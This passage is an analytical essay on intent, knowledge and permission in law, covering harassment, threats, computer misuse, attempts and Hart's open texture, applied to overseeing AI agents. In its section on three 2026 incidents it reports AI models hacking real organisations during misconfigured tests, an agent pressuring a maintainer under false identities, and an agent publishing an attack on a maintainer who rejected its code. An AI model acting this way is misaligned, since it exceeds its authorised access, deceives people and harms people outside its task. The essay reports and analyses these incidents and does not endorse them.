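Both sides accepted that the defence covered Willoughby until June 2007. The UK Supreme Court held by four to one that it did not cover him afterwards. In Lord Sumption's view, purpose is a subjective state of mind, but it requires some minimal thinking. To have the purpose of preventing or detecting crime, a person must have considered the evidence rationally and concluded that his conduct was an appropriate way to do so. A court should not ask whether a reasonable person would have reached the same conclusion. By the end,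 Willoughby's belief that Hayes was guilty no longer depended on evidence, so he did not have the purpose the defence requires.

Willoughby could thus have posted the same letter in May and October of 2007 and had a defence only for the first. The only difference was that his information had changed by October, which changed how the evidence related to what he was doing.

Lord Reed dissented, pointing out that Parliament had written "reasonable" in several parts of the Act where it wanted an objective test, but not in this defence. He doubted that a jury could tell unreasonable conduct from irrational conduct, and he feared that investigative journalists would lose protection. His argument about the wording seems stronger than the majority's. The majority replied mostly on practical grounds. Many harassers are obsessives who believe they are entitled to act as they do, so a defence that required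 only sincerity would cover some of the people victims most need protection from.

The majority's test is also easier for an outsider to apply, because it does not depend on how strongly a person believes something. An investigator can check when the person received contrary evidence and what they did next.

### Must the sender realise that he is frightening?

American law gives senders more protection when a prosecution rests on threatening speech. The US Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned Billy Counterman, who sent hundreds of Facebook messages over about two years to a singer he had never met. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, and each time he opened a new account. In some messages he told her to die, and in others he hinted that he was watching her. Justice Kagan called others "utterly prosaic", except that they came from a total stranger. In one he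 wished her good morning, and in another he asked if she wanted anything from the shop.

The singer stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado prosecuted Counterman under a law against repeated communications that cause someone serious emotional distress and would cause a reasonable person the same distress. The state had to show that a reasonable person would find his messages threatening, but it did not have to show that he realised this. A jury convicted him.

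The Supreme Court set aside the judgment. A message can be a threat whatever its author had in mind, but the First Amendment's protection of free speech requires the state to prove also that the author was at least reckless, meaning he was aware that others could regard his statements as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who fear misjudging how a remark will sound may keep quiet about things they may lawfully say. She accepted that the rule would let some dangerous speakers go free, but thought that requiring purpose or knowledge would free more of them while adding little protection for lawful speech.

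Under the English wording, by contrast, a sender who does not realise he is harassing someone can still be liable if he ought to have realised it. It is less clear how far the American rule reaches beyond threats. Justice Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough in this case, but she pointed out that the charge was stalking and thought the Court did not need to settle the rule for threats in general. Her distinction has some force, since Daniel's nightly text threatens nobody and is alarming because it is repeated after a clear request to stop.

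Kagan also distinguished knowing what a message contains from knowing how it will sound. Someone who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it contains a threat is not liable for the threat. The principal of an AI agent (the person or firm it acts for) may be in much the same position if the agent writes to people and the principal never reads the messages. An American prosecutor would then have to show more than that the messages were frightening, for example that the principal had seen earlier ones or received complaints about them.

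### The coach and the secretary

Even a full transcript and a record of everything the sender knew may not show what an act meant in the place where it happened. *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998; in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*) is a US Supreme Court decision about workplace harassment. Joseph Oncale, who worked on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, alleged that male co-workers there had sexually assaulted and humiliated him. The lower courts dismissed his claim because he and the co-workers were all men, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

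The employer had warned that such claims would turn the law into a code of manners for the American workplace. Justice Scalia answered with the example of a football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as he runs onto the field. No reasonable player would find this abusive, but the coach's secretary could reasonably find the same smack abusive back at the office. Scalia wrote that the effect of such behaviour often depends on circumstances, expectations and relationships "not fully captured by a simple recitation of the words used".

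The case concerned a civil law against discrimination, so Oncale also had to prove that his co-workers treated him this way because of his sex. Scalia suggested several kinds of evidence for this, including a comparison of how the harasser treated men and women in the same workplace. Even a clear recording of one incident could not provide that comparison.

Scalia trusted judges and juries to tell teasing from abuse by common sense. Relying on common sense is reasonable for people who have worked in offices and played team sports, but it gives no procedure to anyone without that experience. It also leaves the deciding fact unwritten. Nadia's message to Daniel is on paper, but no document records that football players accept a smack and secretaries do not.

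### Four testers at midnight

Permission to enter a computer is usually more definite. Companies often pay security testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Suppose four testers each run the same commands against a server at midnight.

Asha has a contract with the server's owner. Boris has no contract and is looking for something to steal. Clara has a contract with a shipping company, but a clerk there mistyped one digit of an address, so the server she enters belongs to a bakery. Dan breaks in out of spite because he believes his client turned down his offer. He has not yet seen the email the client sent that afternoon, accepting the offer and telling him to begin at once.

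Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function intending to secure access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and they know at the time that it is unauthorised. The lack of authorisation is a circumstance element of the offence, and knowing about it is part of the mental element.

| Tester | Did the owner permit the access? | What did the tester believe? | Section 1 offence? |
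|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | That she had permission | No |
| Boris | No | That he had none | Yes |
| Clara | No | That she had permission | No |
| Dan | Yes | That he had none | No, though perhaps an attempt |

The four server logs could be identical except for the addresses. A file of signed contracts would distinguish Asha and Dan from Clara and Boris, but not Clara from Boris. Clara's defence depends on what she believed, and her evidence is the mistyped list her client sent.

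An honest mistake about permission would protect Clara more than an honest mistake about Nadia would protect Daniel. A harasser is liable if he ought to have known that his conduct was harassment, but under section 1 a careless tester who never checked the address is not guilty if she really believed she had permission. She must still believe it each time she enters a command, because the offence depends on what she knows when she causes the computer to perform a function. If she opens a folder and finds the bakery's recipes and payroll, she has good reason to stop.

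### Does a bad motive cancel permission?

Boris wanted to steal, and Dan acted out of spite. Their motives make both look worse, but in American law a bad motive does not by itself turn permitted access into a crime (*Van Buren v. United States*, 2021).

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, could search a database of licence plates as part of his job. He ran a search for an acquaintance who had offered him money. According to the Congressional Research Service, he was authorized to use the database only for law enforcement. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or who "exceeds authorized access" by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain".

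The dispute was largely about the word "so". The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled to obtain the record in that way because his reason was forbidden. The majority read "so" as referring to getting information through the access that the person had. The Court held by six to three that a person exceeds his access when he enters files, folders or databases that are off-limits to him (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). Van Buren's account could reach the database, so he had not committed this offence. The Court concluded that the provision does not cover people with "improper motives" for obtaining information otherwise available to them (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2021).

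Justice Barrett, who wrote the opinion, called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*), meaning that a person either can enter an area of the computer or cannot. She also worried that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who broke company policy by reading the news on a work computer.

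An overseer would find this test much easier to apply than a test of purpose, because she could compare an account's permissions with the files it opened. But the Court did not decide what counts as a gate. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* explains that Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to look to technical limits. If a contract term can also close a gate, the system's settings will not always show whether it was closed.

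The difference would matter for an AI agent that works through an employee's account. An agent asked to book a flight might read the payroll files because the account can open them. If only technical limits count, the agent has bypassed none, even though nobody wanted it to read those files.

### Three incidents in 2026

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. The organisations were not meant to be targets. The circumstance element, lack of permission, was present because a test's designer cannot give permission on behalf of an outside organisation.

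The knowledge element depends on what each model took the systems to be. A model in a security test normally has instructions that describe its targets as part of an exercise, which is some reason to treat whatever it can reach as part of the exercise too. On that evidence it resembles Clara with her mistyped list. The resemblance weakens if the model then comes across a real company's name or real customers' records. A log in which it remarked on such signs and continued would be strong evidence of knowledge against a human tester. (Whether a model can know anything in the legal sense is a separate question.)

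The people who set up such a test might not be guilty either. An engineer who honestly believed that the test was sealed off from the internet did not know that the access was unauthorised, and carelessness is not enough under section 1. A real organisation can therefore be hacked without anyone being guilty of the basic offence, although it may still be able to sue.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported that an agent had pressured a software maintainer by writing under false identities. A maintainer looks after a piece of shared software and decides which changes to accept. The false identities suggest that the agent treated the maintainer as more likely to give way to several people than to one. This inference rests on the agent's method, much as the inference about Counterman rests partly on the new accounts he opened whenever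 the singer blocked him.

False identities can also hide a course of conduct, because five messages from five names look like single messages from five people until someone connects the names. If an agent wrote to two maintainers, one message to each could be enough for a course of conduct, because the 1997 Act has a separate rule for harassing two or more people in order to persuade someone to do something they are not obliged to do. But the Act protects only individuals, so pressing a simulated maintainer in a test would not be harassment under it.

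The third incident happened in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting tool matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him. By Shambaugh's account, it had looked through his past contributions and concluded that he was prejudiced against AI and afraid of competition. He said he turned down the change because the project required a human to take part in any contribution.

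The agent had mistaken the application of a general rule for a personal slight. Its evidence was Shambaugh's record of work, which fits either explanation. In law, this mistake matters mainly to whether the article was reasonable, which is the third defence in the 1997 Act. The first defence, which covers detecting crime, would not help because refusing a code change is not a crime. But a court would have to find a course of conduct before it considered any defence, and a single article is conduct on only one occasion.

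The Act is written for persons, so a claim would have to be against whoever ran the agent. Under one provision, a harasser's conduct also counts as the conduct of anyone who procured it, and that second person is judged by what he contemplated or could reasonably have foreseen. This provision fits software awkwardly because it is written for harassers who are also persons. Lord Justice Jacob's approach to British Gas seems more promising, because he treated the computer's letters as the company's own. An operator who had left an agent alone for a week might still say that he had no warning of an attack, but that would be hard to say if he had read the first article and then let the agent publish a second.

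## Has the law tried to define crimes by outward conduct alone?

For all these offences, courts have to find out what someone intended, knew or had permission to do. Some judges and scholars have proposed limiting that inquiry by punishing only acts that look criminal to anyone who sees them. Such a rule would suit an overseer who has only an observable record.

The best-known name for this idea is *manifest criminality*, which comes from *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978) by George Fletcher, an American criminal law scholar. Under manifest criminality, an act is a crime only if a neutral onlooker could recognise it as one at the time, without special knowledge of what the person intended. Fletcher contrasted this with *subjective criminality*, in which the core of a crime is the intention to violate an interest that the law protects, and the act matters mainly because it shows that the intention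 is firm. A man climbing out of a jeweller's broken window at midnight with a full sack fits the manifest pattern. Coscia's spoofing fits only the subjective one, because a trader with no unlawful intention might also post and cancel a large order.

Fletcher preferred the manifest pattern where it could work, though he accepted that it could not cover homicide, among other crimes. He feared that a search for intentions would intrude too far into private life and lead the state to punish people for being dangerous. He thought that nobody should be convicted unless the act looked criminal, whatever they had intended. Even if it did, the accused could still show that he had no criminal intent.

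### Did theft once have to look like theft?

Fletcher's main evidence was the history of larceny, the old common-law crime of taking goods from someone else's possession to steal them. In the *Carrier's Case* (1473), a foreign merchant gave a carrier some bales to transport, and the carrier broke them open and took the contents. The chief justice of one court thought this could not be larceny, because the merchant had handed over the bales willingly. Another judge, Choke, replied that the merchant had handed over the closed bales but not the goods inside, so the carrier became a thief when he opened them. On Choke's view, selling the bales unopened would not have been a felony.

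Later lawyers adopted Choke's odd distinction. Fletcher's explanation was that breaking open a bale looks like theft, while selling a closed one looks like ordinary trade.

Fletcher argued that the law was changing by 1779. In *The King v. Pear*, a man hired a horse from a stable, said he would ride it to Sutton and return that night, and sold it instead. The jury found that he had meant to sell it when he hired it, and most of the judges upheld his conviction for larceny, although nobody watching him ride away could have seen a crime. According to Fletcher, an influential treatise of 1803 then made the intention at the moment of hiring decisive, so a constable could have arrested Pear as soon as he mounted.

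Weinreb (1980), in *Manifest Criminality, Criminal Intent, and the "Metamorphosis of Larceny"*, disputed nearly every step of this history. Seven of the eight men whose opinions survive from the *Carrier's Case* thought the carrier had committed a felony, and five of those seven treated his intent as the critical issue. None of the eight mentioned how the act looked. Later commentators discussed intent as a separate requirement, and one wondered why a carrier who drew off some of the wine in a cask should be a felon when one who sold the whole cask was not. Weinreb also doubted that the two acts look very different, since a merchant who saw a carrier sell his bales to a stranger and pocket the money would surely call him a thief.

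Weinreb has the stronger historical argument, because he can cite what the judges and commentators wrote, while Fletcher often has to supply a reason that they did not give. Other historical work also weakens the idea that intent became important late. Kleinfeld (2022), drawing on Elizabeth Papp Kamali's study of medieval felony, writes that English criminal guilt has required a guilty mind since trial by ordeal ended in the thirteenth century.

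Fletcher's two patterns could still be useful without the history, but Weinreb also questioned whether onlookers can recognise crimes at all. Suppose two people are fighting over a bicycle. An onlooker cannot tell which one is the thief without knowing who owns it, and ownership is a circumstance element. Even then, the other person may have honestly mistaken the bicycle for his own. The same difficulty arises when a diner takes someone else's coat from a restaurant rack. Treating the diner's act as theft on its face would leave him to prove that he had made a mistake, so Weinreb thought that Fletcher's approach could make convictions easier and liberty less secure.

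### Matches beside a haystack

Judges have tried more explicitly to rely on outward conduct in the law of attempts. A person who tries to commit a crime and fails may have caused no harm, so a court has little to judge him by besides his intention and the steps he took. Intending a crime is not an offence, and preparing for one usually is not either, so the court has to decide when preparation became an attempt.

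An English judge said in 1855 that the act must be "immediately connected" with the crime, but this leaves open how close the connection must be. *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a New Zealand case note from about 1960, describes a clearer answer by John Salmond, a legal scholar who became a judge. In a 1902 textbook, he wrote that an attempt must show "criminal intent upon its face", so no other evidence of purpose can turn an innocent-looking act into an attempt.

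Salmond applied this test in *R v Barker* (1924). According to the New Zealand Herald (1924), Barker had written to a boy and gone to meet him, but the boy's father had seen the letter and the police were waiting. Barker admitted intending to commit an indecent assault. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for attempt, as the Otago Daily Times' *Court of Appeal* (1924) reported. A bystander at the meeting would have seen only a man greeting a boy, so the conviction depends on counting the letter as part of what Barker did.

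In the 1930s, J. W. C. Turner, a Cambridge criminal lawyer, put the test more vividly. He described a silent film of everything the accused did, with nothing to explain his intentions. Someone stops the film and asks the audience what the accused was doing. If the only reasonable answer is the crime charged, he has attempted it; otherwise, he has not yet done enough.

Salmond's example was a man who wants to burn a haystack. In Salmond's view, the man has not attempted arson when he buys matches, because he could be buying them for many reasons. Salmond would convict him if he walked up to the stack, struck a match and blew it out on noticing that someone was watching.

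Glanville Williams, a leading English critic of the test, changed the example so that the man fills a pipe before he strikes the match. The audience could now reasonably think either that he means to burn the hay or that he only wants to smoke, so he is not guilty under Salmond's test. This protects a man who only wants to smoke, but it also acquits one who has a letter in his pocket saying "I'll burn the hay tonight" and confesses as soon as he is caught.

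The test can also identify an attempt too early. Weinreb points out that someone who studies the layout of a bank and collects guns and masks may leave little doubt about his plan while the robbery is still far off. Salmond had used how clearly an act reveals a person's purpose to measure how close the person has come to achieving it, but the two are different.

### Why New Zealand gave up the test

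The New Zealand courts soon made Salmond's test more complicated. In *R v Yelds* (1928), the Court of Appeal said it was following *Barker* but also required proof that the accused had "started out" to commit the offence. Judges then had to decide both whether the act revealed its purpose and whether it was close enough to the crime, although the statute mentioned only closeness.

The results could be hard to defend. In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), a man had climbed into someone else's car and admitted that he meant to steal the battery. He was not guilty of attempted theft, because a person might get into a car for other reasons. The New Zealand Law Reports summarise the rule as "No Conviction if Overt Act Equivocal".

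Parliament ended this in the Crimes Act 1961. An act can now be an attempt if it is closely enough connected with the intended offence, even if no act unequivocally shows the intent.

Even without Salmond's test, not every act by a person with a criminal plan is an attempt. In *Johnston v R* (2016), quoted by Oxford University Press (2018), New Zealand's Supreme Court said that mere preparation is still preparation even if the intent is clear. But a court that knows the plan can classify the act "with greater certainty". Buying matches is therefore not attempted arson, even if the smoker has the letter in his pocket, but the letter can help to show why he struck a match beside the hay.

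### Acts that support other evidence

The Model Penal Code, the American draft code that defines the four mental states, treats the accused's purpose and conduct as separate questions, which Salmond had combined. A prosecutor may prove the purpose with any evidence, including letters and confessions, but must also prove that the accused took a "substantial step" towards the crime. A step is substantial only if it is "strongly corroborative" of that purpose. One of the Code's examples is lying in wait for a victim.

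The act therefore has to support the other evidence of purpose, but it does not have to prove the purpose by itself. Climbing into a stranger's car fits well with an admitted plan to steal its battery, so the accused in *Campbell* could probably be convicted under the Code. The man with the pipe probably could be too, if he wrote the letter. Buying the matches would be a weaker case, because people buy matches every day and the purchase adds little to the evidence in the letter.

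The Code's drafters wanted conduct to count as an attempt at an earlier stage of a crime. Their wording leaves much to judgment, and *Attempt*, a Congressional Research Service overview of American federal law, says the line between preparation and a substantial step can be hard to identify.

### The heroin that was procaine

Some judges still wanted to give more weight to the defendant's outward acts. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Oviedo* (1976), an undercover agent arranged to buy a pound of heroin from Martin Oviedo. The agent tested what Oviedo brought, got a positive result and arrested him. Police found two more pounds of a similar substance inside a television set at his home. A laboratory then found that all of it was procaine, which was legal to sell.

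Prosecutors charged Oviedo with attempting to distribute heroin. He testified that he knew the substance was not heroin and was only trying to cheat the buyer. The jury did not believe him and convicted.

The appeals court accepted that Oviedo had believed he was selling heroin but reversed his conviction. It held that a person's objective acts, without any reliance on his state of mind, must "mark the defendant's conduct as criminal in nature". The acts should also be ones that law-abiding people do not commonly do. Oviedo had said that the substance was heroin and had hidden some of it in a television. If it had been heroin, a court could reasonably have inferred that he knew what he was selling. Because it was procaine, the court thought the same acts were ambiguous and the only remaining basis for conviction was the jury's opinion of what he believed.

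Two years earlier, the same court had upheld the conviction of Roy Mandujano, who took an agent's money, went to look for heroin and came back without any. The court in *Oviedo* distinguished his case because nothing Mandujano did contradicted his statement that he would buy heroin, whereas Oviedo had promised heroin and delivered something else.

The decision in *Oviedo* depended on whether the packet held heroin or procaine, which only a laboratory could establish, so the reasoning is less tied to outward appearances than it first seems. An onlooker would have seen the same sale either way, and even the agent's field test could not tell the two substances apart. The court also called Oviedo's acts consistent with a "noncriminal enterprise", although he said he was swindling the buyer out of several thousand dollars.

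Other courts have been less willing to acquit in such cases. In *United States v. Everett*, another federal appeals court held that Congress meant to punish attempted drug offences even when completing them was impossible. Congress can choose that rule, and the rule catches people like Oviedo, who were willing to sell heroin. But it relies more on a jury's ability to infer what the defendant believed.

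### A man walks behind a woman

The Fifth Circuit was worried about convicting people who deserved it less than Oviedo did. It quoted the legal scholar Enker, who argued that a state of mind cannot be directly proved or disproved. If courts punish only forbidden acts, people who avoid those acts have little reason to fear that officials will misjudge their thoughts.

*McQuirter v. State* (1953) shows why that protection matters. One summer evening in Atmore, Alabama, a white woman walking home with three children passed McQuirter, a Black man, who was sitting in a parked truck. She testified that he said something she could not understand, got out and followed her. She waited about ten minutes outside a neighbour's house, and when she set off again, he came towards her from behind a telephone pole. She sent the children for help, and he turned back. He had not touched or threatened her.

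McQuirter said he had been looking for the man he was travelling with. Police officers testified that he had confessed in jail to planning to attack the first woman who came by, which he denied. A jury convicted him of attempted assault with intent to rape. The Alabama Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and said that in deciding what he intended, the jury could consider "social conditions and customs founded upon racial differences", including that the woman was white and he was Black.

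Every movement the woman described was also consistent with a man walking up and down a street looking for someone. Without the disputed confession, the jurors could infer his purpose only from those movements and their own assumptions about Black men. If Salmond's test had applied, the judge should have acquitted him, because the acts had an obvious innocent explanation and no confession could have made up for that.

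But the test would have protected McQuirter only if the people applying it had recognised the innocent explanation as reasonable. Many white residents of Atmore in the early 1950s might have watched him step out from behind the pole and thought that only a criminal explanation was reasonable. Weinreb wrote more generally that criminality, like beauty, is too often in the eye of the beholder. Fletcher hoped to limit the problem by using a community's sense of what looks criminal only to write general rules, not to decide individual cases. That would help most if the rules named fairly specific acts. Even the Model Penal Code's example of lying in wait might not have saved McQuirter, since a prosecutor could have described standing behind a telephone pole in those words.

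### Can ordinary people tell the mental states apart?

When the act alone does not settle guilt, a jury has to judge the defendant's state of mind. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested how well ordinary Americans distinguish the Model Penal Code's mental states. The study used 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had five versions, which differed only in the sentence that indicated John's state of mind. In the reckless version of the bike story, he knows there is a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks, but leaves them there because he wants to start his carpentry.

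The researchers recruited 1,326 people across all the experiments. In the main experiments, each participant read only one version of any story, so that the differences between versions would not be obvious. In one experiment, 201 people chose which of the legal definitions in front of them best matched John's state of mind.

| John's state of mind | Participants who identified it correctly |
|---|---|
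| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Random guessing would have produced about 20% in every row, so the participants understood something of each category. They were good at recognising purpose and innocence but much worse at the mental states in between. When the researchers were checking the stories, nine criminal law professors read all the versions and classified 84% correctly.

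Other participants rated how severely John should be punished. On average they punished purposeful harm most and blameless harm least, as the Code's drafters would expect, but they treated knowing and reckless harm much alike. Without definitions, their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those six they punished reckless harm more. Neither definitions nor practice at sorting the stories solved the problem.

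This confusion can add decades to a defendant's sentence. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years, while a reckless one carried two to six years and did not require prison.

The experiment was easier than a real trial in one important way, because the stories all but stated what John was thinking. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, no witness at a trial testifies that a defendant was consciously aware of a substantial risk, so jurors have to infer it from what he did. The stories also dealt only with harmful results, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge what someone knew about a circumstance, such as whether Oviedo knew what was in his packet.

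Earlier studies had disagreed. In one, the only distinction participants could reliably make was between intentional and negligent acts. In a series by Paul Robinson and John Darley, people punished knowing harm more than reckless harm, but they saw the versions of each story together, which made the contrast hard to miss. *Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther 2014), a follow-up by several of the 2011 study's researchers, described the participants' difficulty with recklessness as "profound" and extended the experiments.

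A later study came closer to the task that jurors face. beSpacific's *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* reports that mock jurors chose the most culpable mental state in a surprisingly high percentage of cases. The researchers had expected this tendency, because people tend to assume that others control what they do and mean to do it. If real jurors make the same mistake, some people who were only careless will be convicted of intentional crimes. A conduct requirement cannot correct a jury's judgment of a defendant's intent, but it lets an appeals court overturn a conviction that rests on that judgment alone, as the Fifth Circuit did for Oviedo.

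## What does Hart's open texture explain, and what does it leave out?

A jury that knows exactly what a defendant did and thought may still have to decide whether a general word covers it, such as whether fourteen polite texts were "harassment" or a matched price was an "agreement". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of this kind of doubt and called its source open texture. Some writers now use his account to explain why rules for AI systems need interpretation. His account explains less about spoofing or fraud, because those offences can be hard to recognise even when nobody disputes what the words mean.

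### A vehicle in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of standard cases to which it clearly applies, because otherwise people could not use it to communicate. The word also has a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones but lack others. A bicycle, for example, carries a person on wheels but has no engine.

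In the penumbra, somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether a rule applies. Logic does not settle whether a toy car is a vehicle, so a judge has to decide that before she can deduce that the rule excludes it. Hart thought that she should make this choice in the light of the rule's social aims.

Hart criticised judges who hide the choice they make in unclear cases, a fault known as formalism. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a judge defines "vehicle" everywhere by three features of an ordinary car: it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, and it moves under its own power. She must then keep out a child's electric car and let in bicycles, regardless of how much either disturbs the peace of the park.

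The U.S. Supreme Court had faced a real version of the problem in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A federal law made it a crime to take a stolen vehicle across state lines, and the Court held that it did not cover aeroplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly got his example from this case. Hart accepted that a judge might deliberately give a criminal statute the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, because that seemed fairer to defendants. That would still be a policy choice, even if the decision looked mechanical.

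Hart's other opponents were the legal realists, American scholars of the 1930s who emphasised how much freedom judges have. The most extreme of them denied that rules control decisions at all. Hart replied that borderline cases can exist only if the rule clearly settles other cases. Lawyers spend their time on the penumbra because clear cases, such as whether a bus may drive across the park, seldom need a lawyer.

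### Why not write a more detailed rule?

The town council could try to remove the doubt with definitions, but these would also use general words. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that lawmakers should not even aim for a rule that settles every case in advance. Nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances, which he called relative ignorance of fact. Lawmakers also have not decided what they want in cases they have not imagined, which he called relative indeterminacy of aim.

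Suppose the council passes its rule before anyone sells electric toy cars. By excluding ordinary cars, the councillors have put peace and quiet ahead of drivers' convenience. But they have not chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in a toy car, because the question has never come up. When the first toy car arrives, an official has to weigh these two interests, because what the council wanted does not settle the matter. His decision makes both the rule's aim and the meaning of "vehicle" more definite.

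A rigid definition would have spared him the choice, but only by settling it "in the dark", as Hart put it. Hart thought specific rules could still be useful. The law can forbid killing because very few circumstances change how people regard it, and most of those, such as self-defence, are fairly easy to state as exceptions.

Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In "Verifiability" (1945), Waismann asked what we should say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. People seldom hesitate over whether to use the word "gold", as they do with a vague word like "pink", but its definition does not provide for every discovery, so it could become vague. Waismann concluded that we can never fully verify most statements about the physical world. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) points out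 that he was mainly interested in empirical concepts, and that Hart helped bring the idea into the philosophy of law.

Hart used the term more loosely than Waismann. Bicycles and roller skates were familiar in 1958, so the doubt about them was actual rather than merely possible. Indeterminacy of aim is also Hart's addition, since a chemist with a strange lump of metal does not have to consider what a town council wanted. Waismann was describing a limit on what we can verify, but Hart thought open texture benefited the law. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* explains that, in his view, it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors did not foresee.

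### The truck on the pedestal

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart's account of the core was wrong. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it seems as standard a vehicle as any car, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

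Fuller concluded that we need to know a rule's purpose to apply it, even in cases that seem clear. We can exclude a noisy car without stopping to think, but only because any likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, would justify excluding it.

Fuller's second example was a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late sits upright, gently snoring. Another man has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law. The judge might read "sleep" as meaning to stretch out to spend the night, "or as if to spend the night".

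Schauer answers that Fuller's truck works as an example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought of the rule. The rule's words must therefore have some meaning before anyone asks about its purpose in the particular case. Schauer considers the railway station a better example for Fuller, because the passenger was certainly asleep, whereas someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle.

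Fuller is right that a word needs some context. He pointed out that "All improvements must be promptly reported to" means very little until we learn whether the report goes to a head nurse or a town planning authority. But a reader can use this kind of context to understand a word without asking which result would be best in each case. Hart could therefore say that the passenger broke the rule and that the judge has a good reason to make an exception for him. This answer has the advantage of making clear what the judge is doing. However, Hart later conceded, in the preface to a 1983 collection of his essays, that a rule's obvious purpose can help determine what its words mean.

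Fuller's reading of "sleep" also makes the law harder to enforce. A police officer can usually see whether a man is asleep, but not whether he means to stay all night, so she must infer that from the blanket and pillow. The words "as if" help a little because they let her judge by appearances, much as Salmond's test for attempts did. Interpreting a rule by *its* purpose can thus make the result depend on the *actor's* purpose, which is much harder to observe.

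### Rules that hold "unless"

Suppose an ambulance drives into the park to reach a man who has had a heart attack. The ambulance is a vehicle in the core sense, but most people would want an exception to the rule. Philosophers call a rule defeasible if an exception that nobody listed in advance can override it, even when its words clearly apply.

In the 1961 chapter, Hart wrote that a rule "that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". His example was a promise to visit a friend. One may break the promise if keeping it would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill, but this exception does not mean there is no rule requiring people to keep promises.

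Defeasibility and open texture can both leave a judge with a choice, but Schauer (2011) argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that neither implies the other. The language of a rule may be open-textured, but whether officials may add exceptions to it depends on their legal system. One town might allow the park keeper to wave the ambulance through, while another might tell him to apply the words as they stand and leave exceptions to the council. The second town's instruction would be harsh, but the keeper would still be applying a rule.

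The New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) supports Schauer's distinction. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, who had named him in his will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the law on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property. They disagreed about whether the court could make an exception for a murderer, and the majority made one.

Hart had once given the word "unless" a much larger role. In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), he argued that nobody can define a legal concept such as a contract just by listing what it requires. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or another defence. He treated the mental element similarly. On this view, to call an act voluntary is mainly to deny that excuses such as accident or coercion apply, not to report a separate event in the person's mind. Kasatkin, in *Herbert Hart's Doctrine of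 Indeterminacy in Law (1949-1961)*, challenges the usual practice of tying Hart's views on indeterminacy to his later work. Hart came to think that his critics were right about the 1949 paper, and he left it out of a 1968 collection of his essays.

If the 1949 account were correct, an overseer's job would be easier, because she could presume that an act had the required mental element and wait for the actor to offer an excuse. The defences in the Protection from Harassment Act work roughly this way, since the accused has to prove them. But this approach does not fit spoofing, where the prosecutor has to prove the intent to cancel.

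### Unclear words and hidden facts

Open texture concerns what a word covers, and it leaves out the problem of intent that the observer cannot see. A case can present either problem without the other.

| | The observer can see all the relevant facts | The observer cannot see a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The word is clear** | A man drives a car through the park. | A trader cancels an order. Did she have the "intent to cancel" when she placed it? |
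| **The word is doubtful** | A child drives an electric toy car through the park. Is it a "vehicle"? | A debt collector texts a woman every evening. Had she told him to stop, and if she had, is this "harassment"? |

J. W. C. Turner's silent film, from the law of attempts, can help distinguish the two problems. Suppose the film has truthful captions for everything the people in it think, know and have been told. If the trader's caption reads "I'll cancel this before anyone can accept it", the doubt about her disappears. Captions would not resolve the doubt about the toy car, because the audience already knew every relevant fact about it.

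If the council defines "vehicle" as anything with a motor, the keeper knows what to do about the toy car. But Congress has already defined spoofing, and no further definition would help an exchange work out what this trader intended.

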